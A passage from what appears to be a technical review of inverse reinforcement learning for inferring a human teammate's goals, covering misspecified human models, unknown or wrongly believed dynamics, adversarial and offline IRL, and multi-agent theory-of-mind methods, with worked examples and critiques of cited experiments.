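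In this result, the reward is ambiguous even when the model of the person is correct. How much error comes from assuming exponential discounting for a person who discounts hyperbolically is a separate problem, which the paper leaves for later work. The ambiguity matters most when a robot has to do more than predict its partner's actions. A robot could correctly predict that its partner will skip the tedious sanding, but be unable to tell from the partner's behaviour whether a more patient version of the same person would want it done.

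### Small mistakes and large errors

A robot's model of its partner will always be a little wrong, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model leads to only a small error in the reward it infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any recording and any model of the person, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is very far from the one the robot infers. The squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs this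 person by changing the model's probabilities at the recorded actions and almost nowhere else. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to occur in practice, which seems right.

The encouraging theorem bounds the average error in the reward weights:

$$E\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, E_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\right)\right]$$

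Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ the vector of inferred ones. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the model $\tilde\pi$ instead of their real policy $\pi^*$, when both use the true reward. Halving this divergence halves the bound. The theorem assumes that a unique reward fits the data best, which rules out all the ambiguities described so far. It also assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward weights, and $c$ measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that once raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

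The theorem uses the error in predicted actions to bound the error in the reward. It does not bound how well the robot will predict with the reward it has inferred. A corollary bounds the gap between the person's and the model's action probabilities when their discount factors differ, but again only if both use the true reward, and the bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the person and 0.95 for the model, the bound on the extra log loss is 100, whereas treating all five actions as equally likely adds at most 1.61.

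Their experiments are more informative than the bounds. In three small grid worlds, they simulated people who were too short-sighted or too confident of their control over random events. The reward error grew with the error in the human model, without sudden jumps. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues cloned a policy from the pooled recordings and used it as the true human policy. As they moved the robot's model towards this policy in stages, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. The test was favourable because there was only one number to infer and the "human" was itself a model.

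Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that a unique best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. They also reject squared distance as a measure of reward error, because a very small reward and its negative are close by that measure even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

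Their own measure first removes differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They use it to derive the exact conditions under which the reward error stays below a chosen threshold even though the model is wrong, and they conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

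The two conclusions are compatible because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every reward and every person that their framework allows, while Hong and colleagues average over one person's data and make assumptions that rule out the ambiguities. A robot that has to infer one number, such as where its partner wants the table, is closer to the Lunar Lander case. Skalse and Abate's result matters more for a robot with a flexible reward function learned by a neural network. Neither paper bounds the error in the robot's final predictions of its partner's actions.

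### When irrationality helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a perfectly rational partner's reward is often harder to infer than a biased partner's. They simulated agents so that they knew each one's true reward, and gave them biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The robot considered 64 possible rewards and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, using the correct model of the agent's bias.

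In 20 random decision problems, a robot with enough data inferred the reward better from an agent with a bias of some particular strength than from a perfectly rational agent. This was true of every bias except one modelled on prospect theory, in which losses count for more than gains. The pattern was similar in a grid world, and short-sighted behaviour also improved inference in a driving task.

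This is because a rational agent often does the same thing under different rewards. Suppose reaching for a leg is worth 2 to one partner and 1 to another, and reaching for the shelf is worth 0 to both. If they are perfectly rational, both always reach for the leg and the robot can't tell them apart. If they are Boltzmann-rational with a rationality parameter of 1, the first reaches for the leg 88% of the time and the second 73%, so the robot can tell them apart after seeing enough reaches. In the driving example of Chan and colleagues, a rational driver behaves the same whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they do and stays in lane if they don't.

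The benefit depends on the robot modelling the bias. When the robot treated a systematically biased agent as noisily rational, its beliefs about the reward could become less accurate than before it observed any behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues score the probability that the robot assigns to the true reward, so their results don't show how well it would predict the agent's next action. A partner whose varied choices reveal a lot about their reward may well be harder to predict from one step to the next, whereas the rational partners in the example above reach for the leg every time.

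## Known, unknown and wrongly believed dynamics

To work out why its partner carries table legs one at a time, a robot has to know what would have happened if the partner had picked up all four. A reward explains an action by making it better than the alternatives, and how good the alternatives are depends on the dynamics. The examples so far mostly assumed that the robot and its partner both know the dynamics, but the robot may not know them, and the partner may be wrong about them. Skalse and Abate's finding that no standard model is robust to wrong dynamics applies to both problems.

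### When the robot knows the dynamics

The robot is most likely to know the dynamics when its partner acts on a machine that engineers have already measured, such as a robot arm that the partner guides by hand. Most IRL methods would still have to plan afresh for every candidate reward. Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this for movements towards a single target, such as a hand reaching for a part. They describe the movement by

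$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t$$

Here $f(s_t)$ is where the state would go if the person did nothing, and $g(s_t)$ determines how the person's action $a_t$ changes that. Both functions are known, and states and actions are continuous quantities such as positions and forces. Control engineers use costs where reinforcement learning uses rewards, so the value of a state is now the lowest total cost still to come.

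The method assumes that the person always ends up at the target $s^*$. Their movements may vary at random along the way, but the variation has to die out as they approach. Control theory has a standard tool for systems like this, the Lyapunov function, a function $W$ that falls in expectation at every step until the state reaches the target:

$$E\left[W(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\right] < W(s_t) \quad \text{for } s_t \neq s^*$$

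The height of a marble rolling into a bowl behaves roughly this way. $W$ need not measure distance, so it can keep falling while a hand moves briefly away from its target to go round an obstacle. A control Lyapunov function is one that somebody can make fall at every step by choosing suitable actions.

Without discounting, the total cost still to come also falls along the way, because each step incurs part of it. Conversely, every control Lyapunov function is the value function for some cost that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Control theorists call this inverse optimality. Tesfazgi and colleagues therefore search for a control Lyapunov function that fits the recordings and use it as the person's value function.

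To test a candidate $W$, they need to know which actions it implies. A formula gives them directly:

$$a = -\kappa \left[\nabla W(f(s))\, g(s)\right]^{\top}$$

The formula starts from the point where the state would drift by itself and pushes in the direction that reduces $W$ fastest from there. The positive constant $\kappa$ sets how hard it pushes. The method saves time by computing a gradient instead of solving a planning problem.

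The last step is constrained kernel regression. It builds $W$ as a weighted sum of smooth functions centred on the recorded states and on the points of a grid, and chooses the weights so that the formula's predicted next states are close to the recorded ones. Errors count for less where the person's movements vary more, and a small penalty discourages complicated functions. The weights must also make $W$ fall in expectation. This can't be checked at infinitely many states, so the method requires it to hold with a margin at the grid points. If the grid is fine enough relative to how fast the expected change in $W$ can vary between neighbouring points, the margin guarantees that $W$ falls in expectation everywhere outside a small neighbourhood of the target.

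This guarantees that the predicted movement reaches its target, but not that the next predicted action is right. Suppose a hand is 5 cm from a table leg, only the person's push moves it ($f(s)=s$ and $g=1$), and $\kappa$ is 0.2. With $W = s^2$, the formula predicts a movement of 2 cm, which leaves 3 cm to go, then 1.8 cm after the next step. With $W = s^2/2$, it predicts a movement of 1 cm, which leaves 4 cm, then 3.2 cm. Both functions fall at every step and both predicted movements reach the leg, so only the recordings can show which function describes this person.

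In the first of two tests, Tesfazgi and colleagues used a system with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, for which textbook methods give the true value function. They recorded one step of the optimal controller from each of 120 states and checked the constraint on an 11-by-11 grid. The contours of the learned function had the same shape as the true ones where there were data, but elsewhere the learned function lacked the true function's quadratic form.

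In the second test, a person steered a point across a two-dimensional space to a target while avoiding high-penalty areas. The method learned from four trajectories of 11 points each. The learned control law led to the target from anywhere in the space, and its paths looked like the person's.

Neither test measures prediction, though learning a plausible movement from 44 points is impressive. The paper judges both results by looking at plots, reports no error on unseen trajectories, and compares the method with no other. A good match to the training paths is also weak evidence, because the paper proves that some function $W$ makes the formula reproduce noise-free recordings exactly, as long as no two states drift to the same place.

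### The sum-of-squares version

Three years later, *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous time and replaced the kernels with polynomials. A computer can often prove that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, $x^2 - 2x + 2$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1$, so it is positive for every $x$. Applying this technique to $W$ and to the rate at which $W$ falls guarantees arrival from every state, without a grid. The technique requires $f$ and $g$ to be known polynomials.

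Finding $W$ and enforcing the guarantee together is a hard optimisation problem because the set of acceptable solutions is not convex, so the algorithm works in two stages. It first fits a $W$ whose gradient vanishes only at the target, so every other state has a downhill direction. It then lets $\kappa$ vary from state to state and makes it large enough for the person's push to overcome any uphill drift. If the contours of $W$ have the same shape as those of the person's true value function, a suitable $\kappa$ recovers the person's optimal policy exactly. Otherwise, the policy is still optimal, but for a different cost.

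In a simulation with a known value function, the learned contours matched the true ones wherever there were data. When the data were 49 observations from a single quadrant, the predicted paths from the other three quadrants still ended at the target but took the wrong course.

The larger test used 30 handwritten shapes from a public collection, each recorded seven times with 1,000 points per recording. Tesfazgi and colleagues compared the method with adversarial IRL (AIRL) and with CLF-DM, an earlier method that learns the motion itself and stabilises it with a virtual controller. They measured error in three ways. Mean squared error compares two paths point by point, dynamic time warping allows for differences in speed, and piecewise curve mapping compares the shapes of the curves.

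| Average error over 30 shapes | Sum-of-squares method | AIRL | CLF-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (× 1,000) | 67 | 8 | 13 |
| Dynamic time warping | 124 | 333 | 70 |
| Piecewise curve mapping | 85.5 | 334.3 | 54.5 |

Tesfazgi and colleagues emphasise the two lower rows, where their method does much better than AIRL. They also show AIRL's predicted paths diverging on a C-shape and stopping in the wrong place on a Z-shape. But AIRL's mean squared error is about eight times lower, which could matter more when a robot has to predict where a hand will be at a particular moment.

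CLF-DM does better than the new method on all three averages. Tesfazgi and colleagues set its results aside because it plans a path but provides no control law, so a machine following the path would need a separate controller. That is a good reason if the aim is to control a machine, but predicting a partner's path doesn't require a controller, so the comparison with CLF-DM is fair for that purpose.

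The test provides little evidence about intent. The handwriting recordings contain no information about dynamics, so the experimenters invented an unstable system for each shape and treated the writer as if they had been acting on it. The writers never felt the forces that their inferred cost functions are supposed to explain. The experimenters also measured the errors on the same seven recordings that the methods had learned from.

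For a robot teammate, assuming a single target is as restrictive as assuming known dynamics. The sum-of-squares version places the target at the origin of its coordinates, so it needs the hand's destination in advance. Tesfazgi and colleagues point out that many complex tasks are sequences of movements, each with its own target. The robot would then need another method to infer the next target, which is most of what it has to predict in table assembly.

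### When the robot has to learn the dynamics

If the robot doesn't know the dynamics, it could try to learn them from the demonstrations, but people mostly demonstrate sensible actions in sensible places. A robot that has only seen its partner take the long way round the workshop has no record of what happens in the narrow passage, and it needs to know that to explain the detour.

A two-stage method estimates the dynamics from the recorded transitions, fixes them, and then infers the reward. The first stage ignores the partner's choices, which are also evidence about the dynamics. Suppose the partner can take a long route or try a passage and risk getting stuck. Getting through the passage is worth 4, getting stuck is worth 0, and the long route is worth 2. With no data on the passage, the robot might guess that the partner would get through half the time. Both routes are then worth 2, and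 a Boltzmann-rational partner with a rationality parameter of 1 would choose each equally often. If the partner takes the long route ten times out of ten, the robot should doubt its guess, because those choices are about 160 times more likely if the chance of getting through is one in ten than if it is one in two.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, built this reasoning into an algorithm. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations has two parts:

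$$\log P(D \mid \theta) = \sum_t \left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The first part measures how well the model predicts the actions, and the second measures how well it predicts their outcomes. A two-stage method fits the dynamics to the second part only. Herman and colleagues adjust the reward and the dynamics together to maximise the sum of both parts. At each step, their algorithm computes how a small change in a transition probability would alter the value of every action, and therefore the predicted choices. In the passage example, raising the estimated chance of getting through would make the recorded detours less likely under the model, so the algorithm lowers the estimate.

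They tested the algorithm on a navigation task based on satellite images. A simulated agent's moves succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, where failed moves sent it somewhere else at random, so a shortcut through the trees was risky. The algorithm had to estimate two reward weights and 45 parameters of the dynamics. It predicted demonstrations from the true model better than both a two-stage version of maximum causal entropy IRL and a method with no explicit model of the dynamics. It also needed far fewer demonstrations to reach good estimates. It kept this advantage on a second satellite image, where the agent met situations it had rarely or never been in before.

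These are predictive results, and the second image is a real test of transfer. But the simulated agent chose its actions by exactly the formula the algorithm assumed. Herman and colleagues' general formulation gives the agent's beliefs about the dynamics their own parameters, but in the experiments they set those parameters to match the true dynamics. The algorithm also has to go through all states and actions repeatedly, which limits it to fairly small problems.

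A more basic difficulty is that a partner may take a detour because of a preference rather than a risk. In the passage example, suppose the chance of getting through really is one half, but the partner dislikes narrow spaces enough to take 1.6 off the value of going that way. The passage and the detour are then worth 0.4 and 2, just as they are when the chance is one in ten and the partner doesn't mind the passage, so the partner's detours fit both explanations equally well. The satellite task limited this problem by allowing only two features in the reward, the brightness of the image and the location of the goal. With a more flexible reward, the robot would need to see somebody try the passage to tell the two explanations apart.

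### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, needs no model of the dynamics, but it has to run its policy in the environment. It starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps. It runs the policy and records what happens, trains a classifier to tell these recordings from the demonstrations, and uses reinforcement learning to make the policy harder to tell apart from the demonstrator.

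The classifier has a particular form, which allows a reward to be extracted from it:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(F(s,a))}{\exp(F(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a state and action came from a demonstration, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $F$ is a neural network whose weights the training adjusts. The policy then receives the reward

$$\log D(s,a) - \log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right) = F(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

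Suppose that in some state the partner reaches for a leg 88% of the time, while the current policy does so 50% of the time. Given equal numbers of examples from each, the best classifier estimates the probability that an action is the partner's as $0.88/(0.88+0.50) \approx 0.64$ for a reach for a leg and 0.19 for a reach for the shelf. The corresponding rewards are 0.57 and −1.43, so the policy shifts towards reaching for a leg. Once the policy also does so 88% of the time, the classifier can only guess, and both rewards are zero.

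At that point $F$ equals the logarithm of the partner's action probabilities. It is therefore not yet a useful reward, because those probabilities already depend on the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues deal with this by splitting $F$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term of the kind described earlier:

$$F(s,a,s') = r(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The idea is for the shaping term to absorb whatever is specific to the old dynamics, so that $r$ remains valid under new ones.

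Adversarial IRL trains a policy on the consequences of its actions, so nobody has to write the dynamics down. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) points out that adversarial methods therefore need either the real environment or a good simulator. This requirement is harder to meet for a teammate than for a robot learning to walk. The policy is a model of the human partner, so to practise in the real workshop, something would have to take the partner's place and make the partner's mistakes. In practice, adversarial IRL needs a simulator of the task, which must also include the teammate's behaviour if the task involves one.

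The training objective may also help explain the poor probabilities that Kim and colleagues found when they fitted adversarial IRL to people's play. With a perfect classifier, the policy's average reward is minus the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\Vert\, \text{demonstrator})$, which heavily penalises a policy for doing things the demonstrator never does, but only lightly for leaving out things the demonstrator does. If a partner reaches for a leg half the time and for the shelf half the time, a policy that always reaches for a leg has a divergence of only 0.69, although its negative log-likelihood is infinite. Perfect training would remove this error, but with imperfect training the policy's actions can look convincing even when it gives almost no probability to some of the things people do.

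The learned reward and policy may also not match. Tesfazgi and colleagues note that adversarial IRL usually improves the policy by only a few steps before changing the reward again, so the final policy may reproduce the demonstrations well without being the best policy for the final reward. A robot that predicts with the policy could therefore make different predictions from one that plans again with the reward, even in the training setting.

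### Learning from recordings alone

Offline methods learn only from recordings, without acting in the environment. They can learn a model of the dynamics from the recordings and use it as the simulator, but this tends to go wrong because reinforcement learning often finds policies that exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a table leg snaps into place when dropped from a height, the policy will learn to drop legs. A common remedy is to penalise the policy for entering situations where the model is uncertain, but it is hard to design a penalty that identifies those situations reliably.

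Wei and colleagues estimate the reward and the dynamics together, as Herman and colleagues do, but they treat the dynamics as the ones that the demonstrator believes in. Their method maximises the average over the recordings of

$$\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $\hat P$ is the demonstrator's internal dynamics, $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under those dynamics and the estimated reward, and $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the observer thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are. A large $\lambda$ ties the internal dynamics closely to the recorded transitions. With a small $\lambda$, they can drift towards whatever makes the demonstrator's actions look good.

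This drift appeared in a simulation where an agent crossed a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only horizontally or vertically. The method learned from 100 trajectories. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the estimated dynamics contained many impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. The method had partly attributed the agent's progress to overly optimistic beliefs about how it could move. Larger values of $\lambda$ reduced the number of impossible moves and improved the reward estimate. The true reward, expressed as a probability distribution over target squares, put all the probability on the goal corner. The estimate put 0.21 there with $\lambda$ at 0.001 and 0.43 with $\lambda$ at 0.5, compared with 0.36 for a two-stage method.

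A large $\lambda$ also makes the learned policy cautious. The recordings determine the internal dynamics only where there are data. Elsewhere, maximising the objective pushes the dynamics towards outcomes that are bad for the learned policy. The policy has to do well even under these worst-case dynamics, so it stays close to what the demonstrator did. Wei and colleagues call this robustness, and it comes from the prior, without a hand-designed penalty.

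They tested two versions of the method on three simulated walking and running robots, using ten expert trajectories for each robot and three kinds of additional data. Their methods scored best in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best score in two more. The methods did clearly worse in the remaining setting, where the additional data covered little of the expert's behaviour, probably because the worst-case assumption had become too conservative. The version that fits the full objective scored higher than its more cautious simplification in seven settings, but its training was less stable.

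The scores measure how well the learned policy walks or runs, so they don't show how well it would predict the expert's next action. Caution may even make predictions worse. If a trolley appears in a workshop where nobody has used one before, a worst-case model assumes that using it would go badly and predicts that the partner will ignore it. That assumption is safe for a robot that has to do the carrying itself, but the partner may already know how to use a trolley.

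Wei and colleagues also prove a bound that connects prediction with performance:

$$\left|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma (C+1) R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_P}$$

$J$ is the total discounted reward in the real environment, including a bonus for randomness in the policy. The policy error $\epsilon_\pi$ is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and $\epsilon_P$ is the average divergence between the real and the estimated dynamics on the expert's data. $R_{\max}$ bounds the reward per step, bonus included, and $C$ bounds how much more often one policy visits a situation than the other. The second term contains the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so in long tasks errors in the dynamics can reduce $J$ far more than errors in predicted actions.

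The bound is too loose to certify a particular robot. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $C = 1$ (its minimum) and a dynamics error of 0.01, the second term alone is about 25, although the two totals can never differ by more than 20.

### When the partner is wrong about the dynamics

A robot that knows the real dynamics can still misread a partner who doesn't. Suppose the partner uses two buttons, marked "left" and "down", to move a gripper over the bench. The legs are on the left and the screws are at the bottom. A technician has accidentally swapped the wires, so the left button moves the gripper down and the down button moves it left. The robot knows this, but the partner doesn't.

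The partner wants a leg and presses left, and the gripper moves towards the screws. In this example, the partner assigns a value of 2 to the button it believes leads to the wanted part and 0 to the other, and the rationality parameter is 1. If the robot assumes that its partner knows how the buttons are wired, its belief that the partner wants screws rises from 0.50 to 0.88 after one press and to 0.98 after two. A robot that accounted for the false belief would become just as confident that the partner wants a leg.

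Watching more button presses would not reveal the mistake, because both robots predict with probability 0.87 that the partner will press left again. Their predictions differ once the situation changes, as the two rewards' predictions did in the earlier example with swapped outcomes. If the technician repairs the wires, the mistaken robot predicts that its partner will press down, and the other robot predicts left. If the partner gives up on the gripper and walks over to fetch the part by hand, the mistaken robot predicts that they will go to the screws, and if it tries to help before then, it will bring screws.

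Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with this by first learning what a person believes about the dynamics and then inferring what that person wants. They learn these beliefs by having the person do tasks whose rewards the robot already knows. If the robot knows that its partner is trying to get a leg, and the partner keeps pressing left, the most natural explanation is that the partner thinks the left button moves the gripper left.

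For each training task $i$ with known reward $R_i$, the algorithm looks for action values $Q_i$ that make the person's recorded actions likely under the Boltzmann formula. It also requires them to satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = E_{s' \sim T}\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

where $T$ is the person's internal dynamics and $V_i(s')$ is the value of the next state, computed from the same $Q_i$. This equation links the person's choices to their beliefs. The choices determine roughly which actions the person considers good, the rewards are known, and so $T$ has to make up the difference. In practice, the algorithm doesn't enforce the equation exactly but adds a penalty for violating it.

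A robot needs more than one training task to infer what its partner believes about the dynamics. If it only ever sees the partner fetch legs, it could explain everything by assuming the partner believes that every button leads straight to the legs. Adding tasks with other goals rules out such explanations, because the same beliefs have to explain behaviour in all the tasks. Reddy and colleagues also try a prior under which the person expects each action to have the effect that some action really has. This suits swapped buttons, because the partner expects each button to do what the other one does.

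The algorithm depends on known rewards. In principle it could estimate rewards and beliefs together, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to learn. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what a person wants from how they plan.

### What the simulations and the user study found

The first simulations used a seven-by-seven grid in which any square could be the target. The simulated users had the four direction buttons mixed up. When the mix-up was the same everywhere, the algorithm learned the users' beliefs accurately, and more training tasks improved its estimates. Learning was much harder when the mix-up differed from square to square, and the prior based on real actions didn't reliably help.

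In another simulation, the user held a common false belief. The user had to steer an object that kept moving after each push, but believed that it would stop by itself. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user believed the object had no inertia and that the buttons set its speed directly.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether knowing users' beliefs about the controls helps to infer their rewards. They gave maximum causal entropy IRL demonstrations from users whose buttons were mixed up. The method failed to learn useful rewards when it assumed that the users knew the real controls, but succeeded when it used internal dynamics learned beforehand. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated the rewards and the internal dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal dynamics first. Reddy and colleagues measured how much true reward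 a policy collected after training on the inferred reward, which captures intent more directly than scoring predicted button presses would.

In the user study, twelve people played the Lunar Lander game. Its nine possible landing sites served as tasks with known rewards. The algorithm estimated which of 100 randomly drawn settings of the game's physics best explained the players' actions. The learned physics ran more slowly than the real game, which is consistent with the players' tendency to crash as though they had underestimated gravity. Hong and colleagues saw the same tendency in their Lunar Lander recordings.

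The system used the learned physics to predict where a player expected the spacecraft to go next. It then replaced the player's action with the one that would come closest to producing that movement in the real game. It didn't need to know which landing site the player was aiming for. Every participant played 45 episodes with this assistance and 45 without. With it, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

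The system clearly helped the players, but it may not have identified what they believed. With help, the spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, and a slower spacecraft is easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. The study had no condition that only slowed the game down, so it can't separate the two explanations. Players who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react in time might also have acted as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard. In that case, the learned dynamics could still predict the players' actions, but explaining the physics to them would not help.

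The study showed that the players had a lot in common. Each participant was assisted by a model trained on earlier participants' unassisted play, and a model trained afterwards on that participant's own play was the same. If people tend to share misconceptions about a machine, a robot could learn them from previous users and start with a reasonable model of a new partner. The evidence is limited to one game and 100 candidate settings, so smaller differences between players could have gone unnoticed.

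The method also assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has had some practice with a machine but still finds it unintuitive. It's less reasonable for the partner with the swapped buttons, who will probably notice after a few presses that the gripper is going the wrong way. When the partner starts pressing down to move left, a robot that still assumes the old belief will wrongly infer that they now want screws.

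## Simulated teams with known goals

A partner's actions depend on what they believe about the controls and, in a team, about their colleagues. For example, someone who holds a table leg in place expects a colleague to drive in the screw. A robot watching them has to infer both what they want and what they expect of everyone else, and we can't tell from recordings of real people whether it got either right.

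In a simulation, experimenters set the agents' rewards themselves, so they can compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) gives this as the reason for testing a method on simulated agents before trying it on people. Experimenters can also rerun the same team with a single change, such as giving one agent a false belief about a teammate.

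### Why a team is harder to read than one person

Suppose Ana and Ben fasten legs to tables. For each leg, one must hold it while the other drives the screw, and they choose their jobs at the same time. Each gets a reward of 3 if they split the jobs and 0 if they choose the same one. Ben drives the screw 93% of the time, so Ana's expected reward is 0.93 × 3 = 2.79 for holding the leg and 0.07 × 3 = 0.21 for driving the screw. Under the Boltzmann formula with a rationality parameter of 1, Ana holds the leg 93% of the time.

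A robot that applies single-agent IRL to Ana's recordings and leaves Ben out will infer that her reward for holding the leg is 2.58 higher than her reward for driving screws. Its predictions are exactly right while she works with Ben. Then Carla, who holds the leg 93% of the time, replaces him. The robot still predicts that Ana will hold the leg with probability 0.93, but the correct probability is 0.07 once she has got used to Carla.

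The robot could instead treat Ben as part of the dynamics, like a machine on the bench. This works if he behaves the same way in every recording. But Ben is also adapting to Ana, so those dynamics keep changing.

Most multi-agent IRL methods assume that the team has reached an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no member can gain by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs. Yu, Song and Ermon used a version that allows for mistakes when they extended adversarial IRL to several agents in 2019. Every agent's policy has to satisfy

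$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, E_{a_{-i}}\left[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\right]\right)}{\sum_{a'_i} \exp\left(\beta\, E_{a_{-i}}\left[Q_i(s,a'_i,a_{-i})\right]\right)}$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that the agent averages the value of each action over what the others are likely to do.

With this assumption, the robot can attribute Ana's behaviour to a reward for fastened legs and Ben's habit of driving the screws. If it knows how Carla works, it correctly predicts that Ana will switch jobs. But the same rewards allow three equilibria, in which Ana holds the leg with probability 0.93, 0.50 or 0.07. Even a robot that knew both rewards exactly couldn't tell which equilibrium to expect from a pair it had never watched. Wu and colleagues point out that this ambiguity adds to the usual one, that many rewards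 fit the same behaviour.

The assumption may also be false. People who have just met don't know each other's preferences, and a group may not be coordinating. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) criticises multi-agent IRL for assuming coordination, and describes methods that test for it first. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives such a test for teams whose members have different aims but share linear constraints, such as a common power budget. A linear program checks whether any set of utility functions would make the recorded behaviour Pareto-efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. If such utilities exist, the method reconstructs them. A team that passes may still not have been coordinating, because the test only checks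 whether its behaviour is consistent with coordination.

### Reconstructing what teammates believed about each other

Wu and colleagues drop the assumption that teammates know each other's rewards. Their method, MIRL-ToM, is named after theory of mind, a model of what another agent wants and believes. It assumes that each member starts with a list of profiles, or typical reward functions a teammate might have, and works out during the task which one fits. The members communicate only through their actions.

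The method first reconstructs what each member could have concluded about the others. After every recorded action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each profile. This gives a separate belief for every time step, so a member can be unsure of a colleague at step 3 and confident at step 20.

The method then fits each member's reward separately by maximum-entropy IRL. For each candidate reward, it plans that member's actions assuming the teammate behaves as the member would have expected at each step. It doesn't need to solve for an equilibrium of the whole team, and it can fit all members in parallel.

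Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated search-and-rescue task with a Medic and an Explorer. Neither knows at first where the victims are. Only the Medic can triage victims, wait, or call for help. To evacuate a victim, both must be in the same place and choose to evacuate at the same time. The experimenters recorded 16 runs of 25 steps, in which each agent planned two steps ahead and was more likely to choose better actions. The agents knew each other's true rewards in these runs, but the method was not given that fact.

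Wu and colleagues then varied what the method assumed about the teammate. One version used the teammate's true reward. Two others inferred the teammate's profile from a list of three. The first list contained the true reward, its exact opposite and a profile with no goals. The second left out the true reward and contained a profile with no goals, one with only the task features and one with only the social features, such as responding to a call for help.

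| Feature of the reward | True weight | Teammate's reward known | True profile on the list | True profile missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: triage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medic: distance to a victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Medic: call for help | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
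| Explorer: evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: distance to a caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

Wu and colleagues say the weights in the last two columns are very close to those the method found when it knew the teammate's reward. This is true for the Medic, but the Explorer's weight on evacuation ranges from 0.17 to 0.76.

The weights inferred for the Medic are also far from the true ones in every column. Even when the method was given the Explorer's true goals, it assigned the Medic a higher weight for waiting than for evacuation. This is probably because the Medic often has to wait for the Explorer before they can evacuate someone, which looks much like a preference for waiting. A better model of the Explorer would not remove that ambiguity.

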